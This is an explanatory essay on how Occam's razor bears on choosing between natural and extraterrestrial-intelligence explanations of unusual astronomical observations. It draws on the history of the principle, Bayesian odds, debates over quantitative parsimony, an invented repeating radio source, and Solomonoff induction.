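# Occam's razor and the choice between natural and intelligent explanations of unusual observations

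## What Occam's razor says and the choice it is asked to settle

Astronomers and other scientists occasionally record something that no known process explains, even after they have checked the instrument, looked again and worked through the usual sources of error. They can then suppose that an undiscovered natural mechanism caused it, or that an intelligent agent made the object or sent the signal. Because most such observations come from space, the proposed agent is usually an extraterrestrial civilisation. Occam's razor, also called parsimony, is the rule that, other things equal, one should prefer the explanation that assumes less. Many people think this rule settles the choice in favour of a natural explanation.

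Occam's razor sometimes clearly settles the choice between a natural and an intelligent explanation. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober ended a 2015 talk, which PBS Wisconsin carried, with an old comedy routine about why the dinosaurs died out. Aliens land and load all the dinosaurs into spaceships, then decide that a small breeding population will do, put the rest back and fly home. The comedian then remembers that a giant meteor hit after the aliens had left. The meteor explains the extinction by itself, so we can drop the aliens without losing any of the explanation. The choice is harder when nobody has found a natural cause that is sufficient by itself.

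### Where the rule comes from

The rule called Occam's razor predates William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who died in 1347. Medieval philosophers before him had taken a similar idea from Aristotle's remark that nature does nothing in vain. Ockham's own short version, quoted in Sober's *Ockham's Razor* (2026), was that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The formula that made the rule famous, that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity, goes back to an Irish Franciscan, John Punch. He printed nearly those words in 1639 and called them a common axiom of the scholastics, without mentioning Ockham. The name "razor" dates from the same century.

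In the nineteenth century the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton restated the rule as a ban on needless entities, powers, principles or causes. According to Philosophy Now's *Parsimony In as few words as possible*, he aimed it mainly at explanations that suppose an unknown force where a known one would suffice. W. M. Thorburn, whose 1918 paper treated the razor's medieval pedigree as a myth, complained that Hamilton had turned "a sound rule of Methodology into a Metaphysical dogma". The complaint seems a little harsh given Hamilton's main concern, but a rule of method is different from a metaphysical dogma, and people still confuse the two.

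Ockham's own principle was more careful than the slogan. Brower-Toland (2023), in *Deflecting Ockham's Razor*, translates a fuller version that rules out a plurality unless reason, experience, or an infallible authority supports it. By infallible authority, Ockham meant Scripture and church teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* interprets the principle as a caution against endorsing the larger claim without such support. On this reading, someone who has that support has good reason to think the larger claim is true. So Ockham did not object to new entities that experience supports.

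Ockham's younger colleague Walter Chatton argued the opposite: if three things do not suffice to make a statement true, one must posit a fourth, and so on. In Brower-Toland's reconstruction, Ockham answered that a statement can become true without any new thing existing, because the old things may have moved or time may have passed. Four centuries later Kant added the maxim that the variety of entities "should not be rashly diminished". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* treats such maxims, which count against theories that explain too little, as counterweights to the razor.

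Once an observation has survived its checks, as far as anyone can tell the known processes are not enough to explain it, so by Chatton's rule something must be added. Hamilton's ban does not apply, because it covers only cases where a known force can account for the facts. The remaining dispute is over which addition is smaller, and the old maxims provide no way to measure that. They also leave open whether to count kinds of things or individual things.

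Biology has had a similar dispute. Darwin and Wallace used migration and natural selection to explain why regions on either side of a natural barrier have different species. Rival theorists added ancient land bridges, and in the 1950s Croizat added the movement of continents. Critics said the rivals were inventing geography to suit each anomaly, and the rivals answered that migration could not account for the facts. Geologists later showed that continents do move. Parsimony had been a fair reason to ask for better evidence, but it was not a good way to predict what that evidence would show.

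### A rule about existence, probability or research

People use the name "Occam's razor" for at least three rules, which is part of the trouble. One is about what exists, one is about what is probable, and one is about what to investigate first.

Sober distinguishes two versions of the razor for questions of existence. When the evidence does not discriminate between "X exists" and "X does not exist", someone following the "razor of denial" should conclude that X does not exist, while someone following the "razor of silence" should suspend judgement. Sober thinks the razor of silence has a simple justification in probability. The claim "Y and X" can never be more probable than "Y" alone, so leaving X out reduces the risk of error.

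Velasco (2018) disagrees in *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book of the same name. He argues that evidence that is equally probable whether or not X exists is compatible with any probability for X. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery has no evidence that singles it out, but should still believe it will lose. Velasco has not looked for an ant within 100 feet of his front door, but is nearly certain there is one. The objection seems right, and it also applies to civilisations. If an observation is equally probable with or without them, denial, silence and even belief may each be reasonable, depending on how common one already had reason to think civilisations were.

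Using the razor to judge what is probable requires an argument that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Newton argued that God made the world and that God's works "are all done with the greatest simplicity". Few philosophers would now rely on that argument. Richard Swinburne instead holds that simplicity is evidence for truth, and that this is an ultimate principle known without appeal to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity remarks that such a defence can be difficult to distinguish from no defence at all.

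In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys tried to quantify the idea by giving simpler equations a higher probability before any data come in. Jeffreys later proposed a probability of 2<sup>−k</sup>, where k is the sum of an equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients, so that each further unit of complexity halves the probability. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola, one whose squared term has the coefficient zero. "The law is a straight line" therefore entails "the law is a parabola", and a statement can never be more probable than something it entails. The usual fix is to compare straight lines only with parabolas whose squared term is not zero, so that the two exclude each other. An undiscovered natural mechanism and a civilisation also exclude each other as explanations of an observation, so Popper's objection does not apply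 to them, but nobody knows how to work out k for a civilisation.

Sober gives up the general claim that simpler means more probable. Steel's (2016) review of his book, also titled *Ockham's Razors*, explains that for Sober parsimony matters only where it goes along with something else of value. In one of the two main cases, the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. For example, humans and monkeys both have tailbones. Tailbones need to have evolved only once if humans and monkeys share an ancestor, but twice if they don't, so on plausible assumptions the resemblance is more probable if they share one. With other assumptions the result reverses. If two people both carry a gene that leaves its carriers barely able to have children, the shared gene counts against their being siblings, because siblings would need parents who had children twice despite the gene.

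The other case concerns prediction. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit old data closely but predict new data badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived an estimate of predictive accuracy that subtracts a penalty for each parameter. The result is sound but has limited use here, because a simple model known to be false may predict better than a complicated true one, and people who ask whether a civilisation built something want to know what is true.

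Steel infers from Sober's account that every argument from parsimony depends on assumptions about the case at hand and is only as good as those assumptions. Someone who uses the razor to reject a civilisation as the explanation still has to give reasons why, in this case, the natural explanation is more probable or makes the observation more probable. The razor also applies only when other things are equal. The biologist Kent Holsinger pointed out that rival hypotheses seldom explain the same facts equally well, so the razor applies in rather few cases.

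Finally, the razor may be a rule about how to work, under which researchers adopt the simpler theory for now and see how far it goes. Oliver Schulte gave an argument for this that does not assume a simple world. Suppose researchers are looking for an entity that no experiment has yet detected. One follows what Schulte calls the "Occam Rule" and conjectures that the entity does not exist until an experiment detects it, and so changes position at most once. Another conjectures that it exists and gives up after a million negative results. If the two-millionth experiment then detects it, both reach the truth, but the second researcher has changed position twice and the first only once.

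Simon Fitzpatrick objected that even if a method performs well in the long run, that is no reason to expect anything of the next experiment. This is a fair limit on the argument, and it shows the difference between a rule about research and a rule about probability. A person can follow the Occam Rule and still give the entity a substantial chance of existing. Likewise, astronomers who hold that natural explanations come first are talking about the order of work, and some of them may think a civilisation quite possible. Arguments about unusual observations go wrong when somebody moves from "try the natural explanations first" to "the explanation is probably natural" and then to "there is no civilisation", as though these were one claim.

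### Natural and intelligent explanations

A natural explanation here relies on physical, chemical or geological processes in which no intelligent agent takes part. In an intelligent explanation, an agent with aims produced the observation. This is not a contrast between the natural and the supernatural, because a civilisation also obeys physics. Its members consist of ordinary matter, and its machines need energy and give off heat. Ockham held a similar view of artefacts. He thought a house was nothing more than the stones and lengths of wood that somebody had moved close enough together.

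A natural explanation can involve living things. Microbes that change the colour of a planet's air would give a natural explanation, because they have no aims in the relevant sense.

The division into "natural" and "intelligent" is still too coarse for weighing explanations, because some natural explanations suppose much more than others. Comparing four candidate explanations works better. The examples below concern an imaginary source in the sky that brightens every few hours.

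| Explanation | What it supposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known process or error | Something already familiar, which the observers overlooked or misread | A satellite that catches the sunlight, or a faulty detector |
| Unknown mechanism under known laws | Accepted physics in an arrangement nobody has worked out | Two stars that exchange gas in a way no model includes |
| Unknown law | A regularity of nature missing from present physics | An undiscovered force that makes the source flare |
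| Civilisation | Extraterrestrials, or something they built | A beacon |

Known processes and errors stay on the list after the first checks because checks can miss them. Human technology belongs in the same category, even though intelligent agents made it, because it requires no new assumptions. The two middle candidates together make up what people usually mean by an unknown natural mechanism, but a new force is a much larger assumption than a new arrangement of gas and gravity because it changes physics. Either candidate may include unconceived alternatives, which are explanations nobody has yet put into words. A civilisation that exploits an unknown law counts as a civilisation, so the four candidates do not overlap and we can divide a total probability of one among them.

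### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such probabilities after an observation. It uses the prior of an explanation, which is its probability before one takes the observation into account, and its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true. "Likely" and "probable" mean the same in everyday English, but Sober, in the talk that PBS Wisconsin carried, used noises in the attic to distinguish them. If gremlins were bowling up there, noises would be nearly certain, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood even though it is very improbable.

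For two rival explanations, the theorem takes a short form:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the likelihood of one explanation divided by the likelihood of the other. With H₁ and H₂ for the explanations, O for the observation, and P(O | H₁) for the probability of O if H₁ is true, the same rule reads:

P(H₁ | O) / P(H₂ | O) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂)]

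A householder hears scratching in the attic at noon. Suppose that in this district nine attics have mice for every one that has squirrels. Mice are active mostly at night and are audible at noon on one day in ten, while squirrels are audible at noon on eight days in ten. The prior odds on squirrels are 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is 0.8 divided by 0.1, which is 8, so the new odds are 8 to 9. If there are no other candidates, the probability of squirrels has risen from 10% to about 47%. The noise was strong evidence for squirrels, but mice are still slightly more probable.

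But there may be other candidates. Suppose the householder allows for causes not yet thought of, gives them three times the prior weight of squirrels, and guesses that they would make a noise at noon half the time. Multiplying each prior weight by its likelihood gives 0.8 for squirrels (1 × 0.8), 0.9 for mice (9 × 0.1) and 1.5 for everything else (3 × 0.5). The odds of squirrels against mice are still 8 to 9, but the probability of squirrels is now 0.8 out of 3.2, or 25%. A comparison between two named explanations can be correct and leave both improbable, which matters a good deal when one of the rivals is a mechanism that nobody has described.

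Parsimony can enter this calculation in two places. It may lower the prior of an explanation that assumes more, which Velasco notes is sometimes treated as the standard Bayesian defence of the razor. It may also lower the likelihood of an explanation that is compatible with a great many different observations, a penalty known as the Occam factor.

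## Counting what each explanation adds

It is easy to tell which of two explanations assumes less when one contains everything in the other and adds something. "A meteor" assumes less than "a meteor and a visit from aliens". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a theory is committed to whatever must exist if the theory is true, and it is more parsimonious than a rival if its commitments are only part of the rival's. This test cannot rank an undiscovered arrangement of gas around a star against a distant radio transmitter, because each explanation includes something that the other leaves out. Ranking them requires counting, and philosophers disagree about what to count.

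### Kinds and individuals

Qualitative parsimony means assuming few kinds of thing, and quantitative parsimony means assuming few individual things. A theory that assumes a trillion particles of one new kind is qualitatively parsimonious but not quantitatively. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the two terms, thought that only kinds mattered. "I recognise no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony," he wrote in 1973. On his view, once an explanation assumes one extraterrestrial, assuming more of the same kind does not count against it.

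Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, defends counting individuals too, using two cases from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists were puzzled that some atomic nuclei lost more energy in emitting an electron than the electron carried away. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in such reactions. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an undetected neutral particle, later called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. Two neutrinos with half that energy each would have explained the measurements equally well, as would seventeen million with smaller shares. Pauli and Enrico Fermi, who developed the theory, hardly considered any number but one. Nolan argues that if the number of individuals did not matter, they should have suspended judgement about it, but it seems wrong to fault them for not doing so.

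In the seventeen-million theory, every neutrino carries a share of the missing energy, and without any one of them the total would fall short. The extra neutrinos are therefore not idle, unlike aliens who leave before the meteor hits, and a ban on idle entities does not exclude them. If the theory is a bad one, the reason must be the number of neutrinos it posits.

In the other case, from chemistry, two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, although Amedeo Avogadro's assumptions implied there should be only one. He concluded that each oxygen molecule contains two atoms and splits in half. Any other even number of atoms would also have fitted the results, but Avogadro chose the smallest, which turned out to be correct.

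Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, argues that the smaller number is better because it leaves less to explain. The nuclei also lost half a unit of spin, a property that each type of particle has in a fixed amount. One neutrino with spin 1/2 accounts for the loss, and so do ten neutrinos with spin 1/20. But no experiment had ever found a loss of 1/20 or 9/20. Someone who posits one neutrino can explain this by saying that no particles with such small spins exist, while someone who posits ten needs an extra law, for example that neutrinos always come out in tens.

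As Baker explains, this argument covers only "additive" cases, where identical things each contribute a share of some total, and it works only if the things are new. If physicists already accepted particles with spin 1/2 and particles with spin 1/20, there would be little reason to prefer one of the first kind to ten of the second. The argument also doesn't cover the choice between one unseen planet and, say, 107 of them to explain why a known planet strays from its predicted orbit, since planets differ and their pulls can cancel. *Quantitative parsimony* (Jansson and Tallant, 2016) gives a separate justification based on probability. Several unseen planets would have to move in rather special orbits to imitate the pull of one, which is improbable.

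Neither argument applies well to the size of a civilisation. Its millions of members do not each supply a share of a radio signal, and they do not need improbable coordination to look like a smaller population. Only Baker's more general point, that an explanation should not create puzzles it cannot resolve, might carry over. A civilisation powerful enough to send one signal across interstellar space raises the question of why nobody has noticed anything else it does.

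We also have to decide which things to count together. Nolan argues for counting within each kind, because a grand total would be useless to someone who believes that infinitely many numbers exist, since they could add seventeen million neutrinos without changing it. He also thinks that going from one thing to thirty-one matters more than adding thirty to billions. How much a second civilisation counts against an explanation therefore depends on how we classify it. It would double the number of technological civilisations we know of, but if we count its members as intelligent animals, it would add a few billion to the billions we already know of, which is a much smaller proportional increase.

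### Counting only what is fundamental

In 2015 Jonathan Schaffer proposed replacing the razor with a rule he called the Laser: do not multiply *fundamental* entities without necessity. Fundamental things do not depend on anything else for their existence. Everything else, including tables and squirrels, is derivative, and on Schaffer's view the number of derivative things in a theory does not count against it.

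*The Razor and the Laser*, by Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, retells his main example, which concerns two imaginary physicists. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that all of Esther's particles are made up of ten types of string. Feng's theory is plainly an advance, but it includes all of Esther's particles plus the strings, so an ordinary count of entities favours Esther's theory. If we count only fundamental types, Feng's theory has ten and Esther's has 100.

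Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra answer that the example cannot show that derivative entities don't count against a theory. They say Feng's theory explains everything Esther's does and also explains her particles, which is reason enough to prefer it. They compare a theory with ten fundamental entities and nothing else to one with nine fundamental entities that together produce a thousand derivative ones. If the two explain equally much, the thousand extra entities look like a defect. Baron and Tallant, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that the Laser does not match how scientists choose theories. For example, chemists preferred to assume few atoms in Avogadro's molecules, even though atoms are not fundamental.

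Schaffer thinks biologists have no reason of economy to resist one more squirrel or one more species of roundworm. People reject Bigfoot because hoaxes explain the evidence more simply, not because Bigfoot would add an animal to the world. Telekinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought, is different because it seems to require an undiscovered fundamental force. By this standard, a civilisation is like another squirrel, and an unknown law of nature is like telekinesis. A follower of Schaffer should therefore regard a civilisation as more economical than a new force, which is not what people expect when they appeal to Occam's razor.

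Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra find one limited argument for the Laser, based on probability. If several fundamental entities are equally probable and independent, a theory that needs one of them can be more probable than a theory that needs two, even if that one entity gives rise to more derivative things. But ordinary matter can exist without producing a civilisation, so this argument does not show that a civilisation is probable in a particular place. Though a squirrel on the Moon would consist of the same kinds of atoms as a squirrel in a park, biologists accept one more squirrel in the park because they know that squirrels live there.

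### A repeating radio source

An invented case shows how much depends on what is counted. Suppose a radio telescope picks up bursts from the position of an ordinary star. A burst of nine pulses arrives every 71 minutes, with the same uneven gaps between the pulses each time. A second telescope records the same pattern. No known source behaves this way.

A software fault would be a known kind of error. Both telescopes use the same timing program, and a bug in it would make a steady source appear to pulse. This explanation requires assuming that both observatories have the bug, that it appears only with this star, and that the checks missed it.

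The radio signal might come from an unknown mechanism that obeys known laws, such as a ring of gas around the star. In this case, the star emits radio waves steadily, but nine clouds circle it every 71 minutes and the waves reach us only through the gaps between them. For this to work, the clouds must keep their spacing and we must happen to see the ring edge-on.

One explanation is that an undiscovered field, governed by an unknown law, switches the star's radio emission on and off. This explanation adds the assumption that every earlier experiment failed to detect the field.

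Finally, a civilisation may have built a transmitter near the star. This explanation requires life to have begun there and evolved into a species that makes things. The species must also have developed powerful radio, had some reason to send this pattern, and sent it at the right time for it to reach Earth now.

The table leaves out the star itself, which all four explanations accept.

| Explanation | New basic ingredients of nature | New kinds of thing of any sort | New individuals | New laws | Auxiliary assumptions |
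|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known process or error (software fault) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown mechanism under known laws (ring of gas) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown law (new field) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Civilisation (transmitter) | 0 | 1 | Millions | 0 | 5 |

Counting basic ingredients or laws puts the transmitter, the software fault and the ring of gas in a tie, with the new field last. Counting individual entities puts the transmitter last by a wide margin and the new field level with the fault. The new field needs the fewest auxiliary assumptions, and the software fault, which most astronomers would check before anything else, ranks third. If all kinds of thing count equally, the ring, the field and the transmitter tie.

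What counts as an addition is also debatable. A ring of gas clouds may be a new kind of object or just gas in an unusual place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about a newly found particle made of known parts in a new arrangement. It adds that a new kind of matter seems to need far more justification than a new subspecies of spider. Most people would agree, but there is no accepted scale for measuring how much more.

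Auxiliary assumptions are even harder to count. "Somebody near that star is sending us a signal" is one sentence, but one could divide it into fifty. One can choose a language and measure the length of the shortest description in it, but then one has to justify the choice of language. This difficulty matters because some writers think assumptions are the right thing to count. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which proposes an explanation for why we see no extraterrestrials, treats the razor as a principle about the complexity of an argument and denies that nature has to be as simple as possible.

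An explanation that needs fewer assumptions of one kind can need more of another. Pauli added a particle to keep a law that Bohr would have given up. Physicists who sided with Pauli considered changing a central law worse than adding a new kind of particle. That was a reasonable judgement about physics, but nobody could have reached it by counting assumptions.

The row for the ring of gas can be filled in only because somebody has described the ring, and an explanation nobody has thought of has no row. People often compare a civilisation, which requires a long list of assumptions, with "something natural", which has no list because nobody has said what it is. A fair comparison needs equal detail on both sides, and "some natural process did it" is about as short as "some civilisation did it".

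### Whether a civilisation is a new kind of thing

The zeros in the civilisation's row rest on an argument that many defenders of such explanations use. Technological life exists on Earth and consists of ordinary matter, so a second example would add no new kind of thing and change no law. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, applies this reasoning to the idea that a civilisation is active on Earth today. Lane argues that goblins in the attic would conflict with what we know about reality, whereas visitors from another planet would only be an actual case of something we already know is possible, and that an alien spacecraft's arrival would not require us to revise any scientific theory.

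Astronomers already know that human-made objects can turn up among natural ones in space and behave oddly. In September 2020 the Pan-STARRS telescope detected an object, 2020 SO, that departed from the path gravity alone would have given it, although it gave off no gas as a comet would. *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* recounts that it turned out to be a stray rocket booster from an old mission to the Moon.

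The claim that an intelligent explanation requires no change to natural law depends on what the technology has to do. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) discusses Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Magic here means an apparent suspension of natural law. Science assumes that natural law holds, so researchers who attribute an observation to such technology risk no longer doing science.

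A definition can easily hide this risk. Sheikh (2025), in *Aliens of the Gaps?*, counts physical possibility as a merit of explanations that involve aliens, because aliens by definition obey the true laws of physics, even if they break the laws as we understand them. Under that definition, no observation could make an alien physically impossible, but an alien explanation may still require us to revise our physics. If a craft seems to accelerate with no force acting on it, the explanation needs both a civilisation and a revision of physics, so the entry under "new laws" should be 1. Lane sets aside the reported abilities of such craft when making the point about theories, and adds that we may not have the true laws anyway. For the radio source, the zero is fair because human engineers can build transmitters that send nine pulses.

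It also seems correct that a civilisation is not a new kind of thing, at least if the kind is "technological life". But this shows only that such a thing can exist, which is also true of a squirrel on the Moon.

### The history behind a civilisation

The opposite argument is that assuming a civilisation also means assuming an origin of life, a long evolutionary history, a technology, a motive, and a presence at the right place and time. Sheikh objects that explanations with aliens usually involve many entities and assumptions, and that they set arbitrary limits on what the aliens can do. They also become ad hoc once somebody asks for details. If a strange object vanishes from view, defenders of the alien explanation add a cloaking device or enormous speed just to account for the disappearance.

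Sheikh's comparisons show that how simple an explanation seems depends on what is counted. Sheikh judges God a simpler explanation than aliens, mainly because God is a single entity without arbitrary limits. But Sheikh judges aliens simpler than jinn, the shape-shifting spirits of Islamic theology, because aliens add no new kind of entity.

An intelligent explanation does have these requirements, but a natural explanation also depends on earlier events. For the ring of gas, a cloud of hydrogen must have collapsed into a star, and something must have supplied nine clouds and put them in orbit. Nobody counts the star's formation against the natural explanation, because known processes form stars all the time. To be consistent, we should count a step against either explanation only if known processes don't routinely produce it.

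The steps to a civilisation are not routine in this sense. We know that each of them happened on Earth, and we do not know how often they happen elsewhere. Their number, however, says little about how much they should count against the explanation. The probability of the whole history is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(all five steps) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s₅ | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

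If each of the five factors is 0.9, their product is about 0.59. If each is 0.1, the product is one in 100,000. An explanation that posits a new field and needs only one auxiliary assumption, with a probability of one in a million, is less probable than either. So the objection that a civilisation "assumes too much" has force only to the extent that some of the steps are improbable, and judging that requires biology and astronomy.

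The motive deserves more suspicion than the other steps because almost nothing limits what we can say about the aims of a species nobody has met. An author who has already seen the signal can always choose a motive that fits it. By contrast, chemistry and evolution limit what we can say about the origin of life.

### Whether a mind is a simple explanation

Explanations that cite an agent often feel simple. If someone comes home to find the desk by the window, "my sister wanted more light" is a complete answer without any mention of her muscles or nerves. The philosopher Richard Swinburne calls this personal explanation. In Sheikh's summary, a scientific explanation cites starting conditions and laws of nature, while a personal explanation cites the action of a free rational agent. Swinburne argues that the existence of God is a very simple hypothesis because it assumes one person with unlimited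 power and knowledge. Any limit, he argues, would need a further explanation of why it is where it is.

Richard Dawkins argued in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a being able to design a universe, and to attend to everything in it, would have to be at least as complex and improbable as the universe itself. He concluded that explaining organised complexity by such a designer replaces one problem with a larger one. Brenner (2017) notes that philosophers have cited simplicity in support of both theism (Swinburne) and atheism (Graham Oppy).

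Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "simple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and complexity of a theory's hypotheses, from parsimony, which concerns the things that must exist for the theory to be true. "My sister moved it" is an elegant explanation, even though the sister, with about 86 billion neurons, is one of the most complicated objects anyone has studied.

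There are two main answers to Dawkins. One, which Alvin Plantinga gave in a 2007 review of the book, is that God has no parts and so is not complex by Dawkins's own earlier account, on which a complex thing has parts arranged in a way that is unlikely to have come about by chance. The other is Swinburne's argument from unlimited power. Neither answer shows that a civilisation is a simple explanation, because a civilisation has bodies, machines and probably institutions, and its power is limited.

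The other answer is that a good explanation may be more complex than the thing it explains. Plantinga imagines explorers who find working tractors on a distant planet and infer that intelligent beings live there. It would be silly to object that the builders must be at least as complex as the tractors. Archaeologists make the same inference whenever they attribute a chipped flint to a toolmaker, whose brain was far more complex than the flint. This answer seems right, and it means there is no general rule against explaining simple things by more complex ones.

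Dawkins's objection is strongest against someone who wants to explain where complexity comes from, because a complex designer leaves that question open. An astronomer who attributes nine radio pulses to a transmitter is not trying to answer it. Dawkins himself allowed that extraterrestrials might seem godlike to us, but held that they would differ from gods because they would have evolved from simpler beginnings. The complexity of minds is therefore a more limited objection to an ordinary civilisation. It still matters for the pulses because astronomers have no independent evidence of a civilisation at the star, whereas archaeologists do have independent evidence that toolmakers lived where the flints lie.

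### Civilisations that make universes

The objection applies fully to a more ambitious proposal. The philosopher Clément Vidal has developed the idea, which he calls cosmological artificial selection, that intelligent life in an earlier universe made ours and influenced its physical constants, perhaps by breeding universes much as farmers breed cattle. Its closest rival is cosmological natural selection, in which universes reproduce through black holes with slightly altered constants, without any intelligence involved. Rüdiger Vaas objected that Vidal explains our complex universe by something even more complex, engineers who can make universes, when an explanation should account for complex things by simpler ones.

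Vidal accepts that explanations normally run from the simple to the complex, but argues that this pattern does not hold for an ultimate explanation of everything. He points out that one can ask where any starting point came from, whether it is a fundamental theory, a god or a multitude of universes, so the question of who made the makers is no more a problem for his proposal than for the others. He also argues that an infinite regress need not be vicious. To keep the problem from growing at each step, he suggests an endless cycle of universes with no first member, in which later universes are no better tuned than earlier ones.

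Vidal also argues that his own proposal, artificial selection, has a wider scope. Natural selection among universes addresses only why the laws and constants are as they are, while artificial selection is also meant to address what role intelligence has in the universe and how it might survive indefinitely. He concedes that artificial selection is not at all a simple explanation of the laws alone, and that natural selection is a much better one.

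That concession seems to settle the question for anyone who began with an observation. A theory's giving life a purpose is evidence for the theory only if there is independent reason to think that life has that purpose. The endless cycle avoids a contradiction but leaves the engineers' existence unexplained in every cycle, whereas a civilisation inside our universe could have evolved from simple chemistry. Vidal also allows a weaker version in which intelligent life may make universes in the future, although nobody made ours. Vaas's objection does not apply to that version, because it no longer explains any feature of our universe.

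### Which readings count against a civilisation

If the razor concerns basic ingredients or laws, it gives no reason to prefer an unknown mechanism to a civilisation whose technology stays within known physics. It then counts more heavily against an unknown law. The same is true of the Laser. If we count finer kinds instead, the explanations tie, or the result depends on the labels we choose.

Counting individuals is the only method that ranks a civilisation last among the explanations without drawing on biology or astronomy. It counts every inhabitant against the explanation, and the arguments that make sense of Pauli's single neutrino don't support doing that. Counting auxiliary assumptions can also rank a civilisation last, but that ranking means little without an estimate of how probable the assumptions are.

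The razor alone does count against a civilisation that explains nothing, like the aliens in the dinosaur routine. If astronomers found the nine clouds of gas and showed that they produced the pulses, even a follower of Schaffer should drop the transmitter. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue that superfluous derivative things make a theory less acceptable, whether or not useful ones do. A mechanism that nobody has yet described cannot make the transmitter superfluous in this way.

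## Making the intelligent explanation predict something

An explanation can introduce few new entities and still fail to explain why one thing happened instead of another. People credit the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein with the joke that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short, the lady already exists, and the explanation fits any fact. "Extraterrestrials did it" is even shorter and also fits any fact.

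### Why "a witch did it" is not a short explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, answers Heinlein in *Occam's Razor*, on the site Read the Sequences. He argues that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity, because the listener already knows the concepts behind the words. We could replace Heinlein's sentence with one invented word, but the explanation would be no simpler, because we would first have to tell the listener what the word meant. The word "witch" is also short, but it stands for some extraordinary claims.

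Anger feels simple for the same reason that "my sister moved the desk" does. Norse people could attribute lightning to an angry Thor in a few words because they knew anger from experience. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person, but a computer program that simulates them is far easier to write than one that simulates Thor's mind. Yudkowsky therefore proposes measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

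A worse fault of the witch explanation is that it doesn't shorten the description of what happened. A message telling a friend that a witch produced the sequence 0101010101 still has to include all ten digits, whereas "01, five times" is shorter. Yudkowsky calls the accusation of witchcraft a "useless prologue". In Heinlein's version, the word "it" stands for the entire observation without describing it.

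"A civilisation sent it" has this fault too. For the imaginary source that sends nine unevenly spaced pulses every 71 minutes, we would still have to list every gap between the pulses. The ring of gas does only a little better. It explains why the pattern repeats every 71 minutes, which is how long the clouds take to go round, but we would still have to state the spacing of the nine clouds.

### Measuring a description in bits

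In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a measure of probability. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and write its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Solomonoff's measure of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives the formula:

M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>

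The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. A program of k bits contributes 2<sup>−k</sup>, the probability of producing exactly those bits with k coin tosses. Ten extra bits therefore make a program 1,024 times less probable. Jeffreys's rule for equations also halved the probability for each unit of complexity, but he counted features of an equation instead of Solomonoff's bits of code.

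On this scale, an extra bit is justified only if it at least doubles the probability of the data. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. A fair coin produces that sequence one time in 64. A program in which somebody fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence gives it a probability of one, which is 64 times higher. But storing the sequence takes six more bits, which makes the program 64 times less probable and cancels the gain. Without this penalty, we would believe that every fair coin had been fixed to land as it did. The same penalty applies when we explain a pattern we received by supposing that an alien wanted exactly that pattern.

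Solomonoff's measure still depends on a choice of language, because somebody has to choose the universal computer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a suitable choice of machine can make any string as simple as one likes. For example, one could design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" prints all nine pulses, or simulates Thor.

Defenders reply that any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so two measures can differ only by a constant factor. Their predictions also converge as data accumulate, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains. But if the translation program has 200 bits, that factor could be as large as 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Someone who has recorded one strange source has far too little data to overcome a difference that large.

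Another problem is that no algorithm can compute the measure. People have to use computable approximations, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that these lose the guaranteed convergence that was supposed to answer the objection about language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the difficulty to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method could eventually learn every computable pattern of 0s and 1s. We could then build a sequence by computing, at each step, the probability the method gives each digit, and writing down a digit whose probability is at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns it, so no such method can exist.

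Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's approach does not justify Occam's razor. According to the summary of this argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the choice of machine stops mattering only with unlimited data, and the supposed justification then amounts to an assumption of computability.

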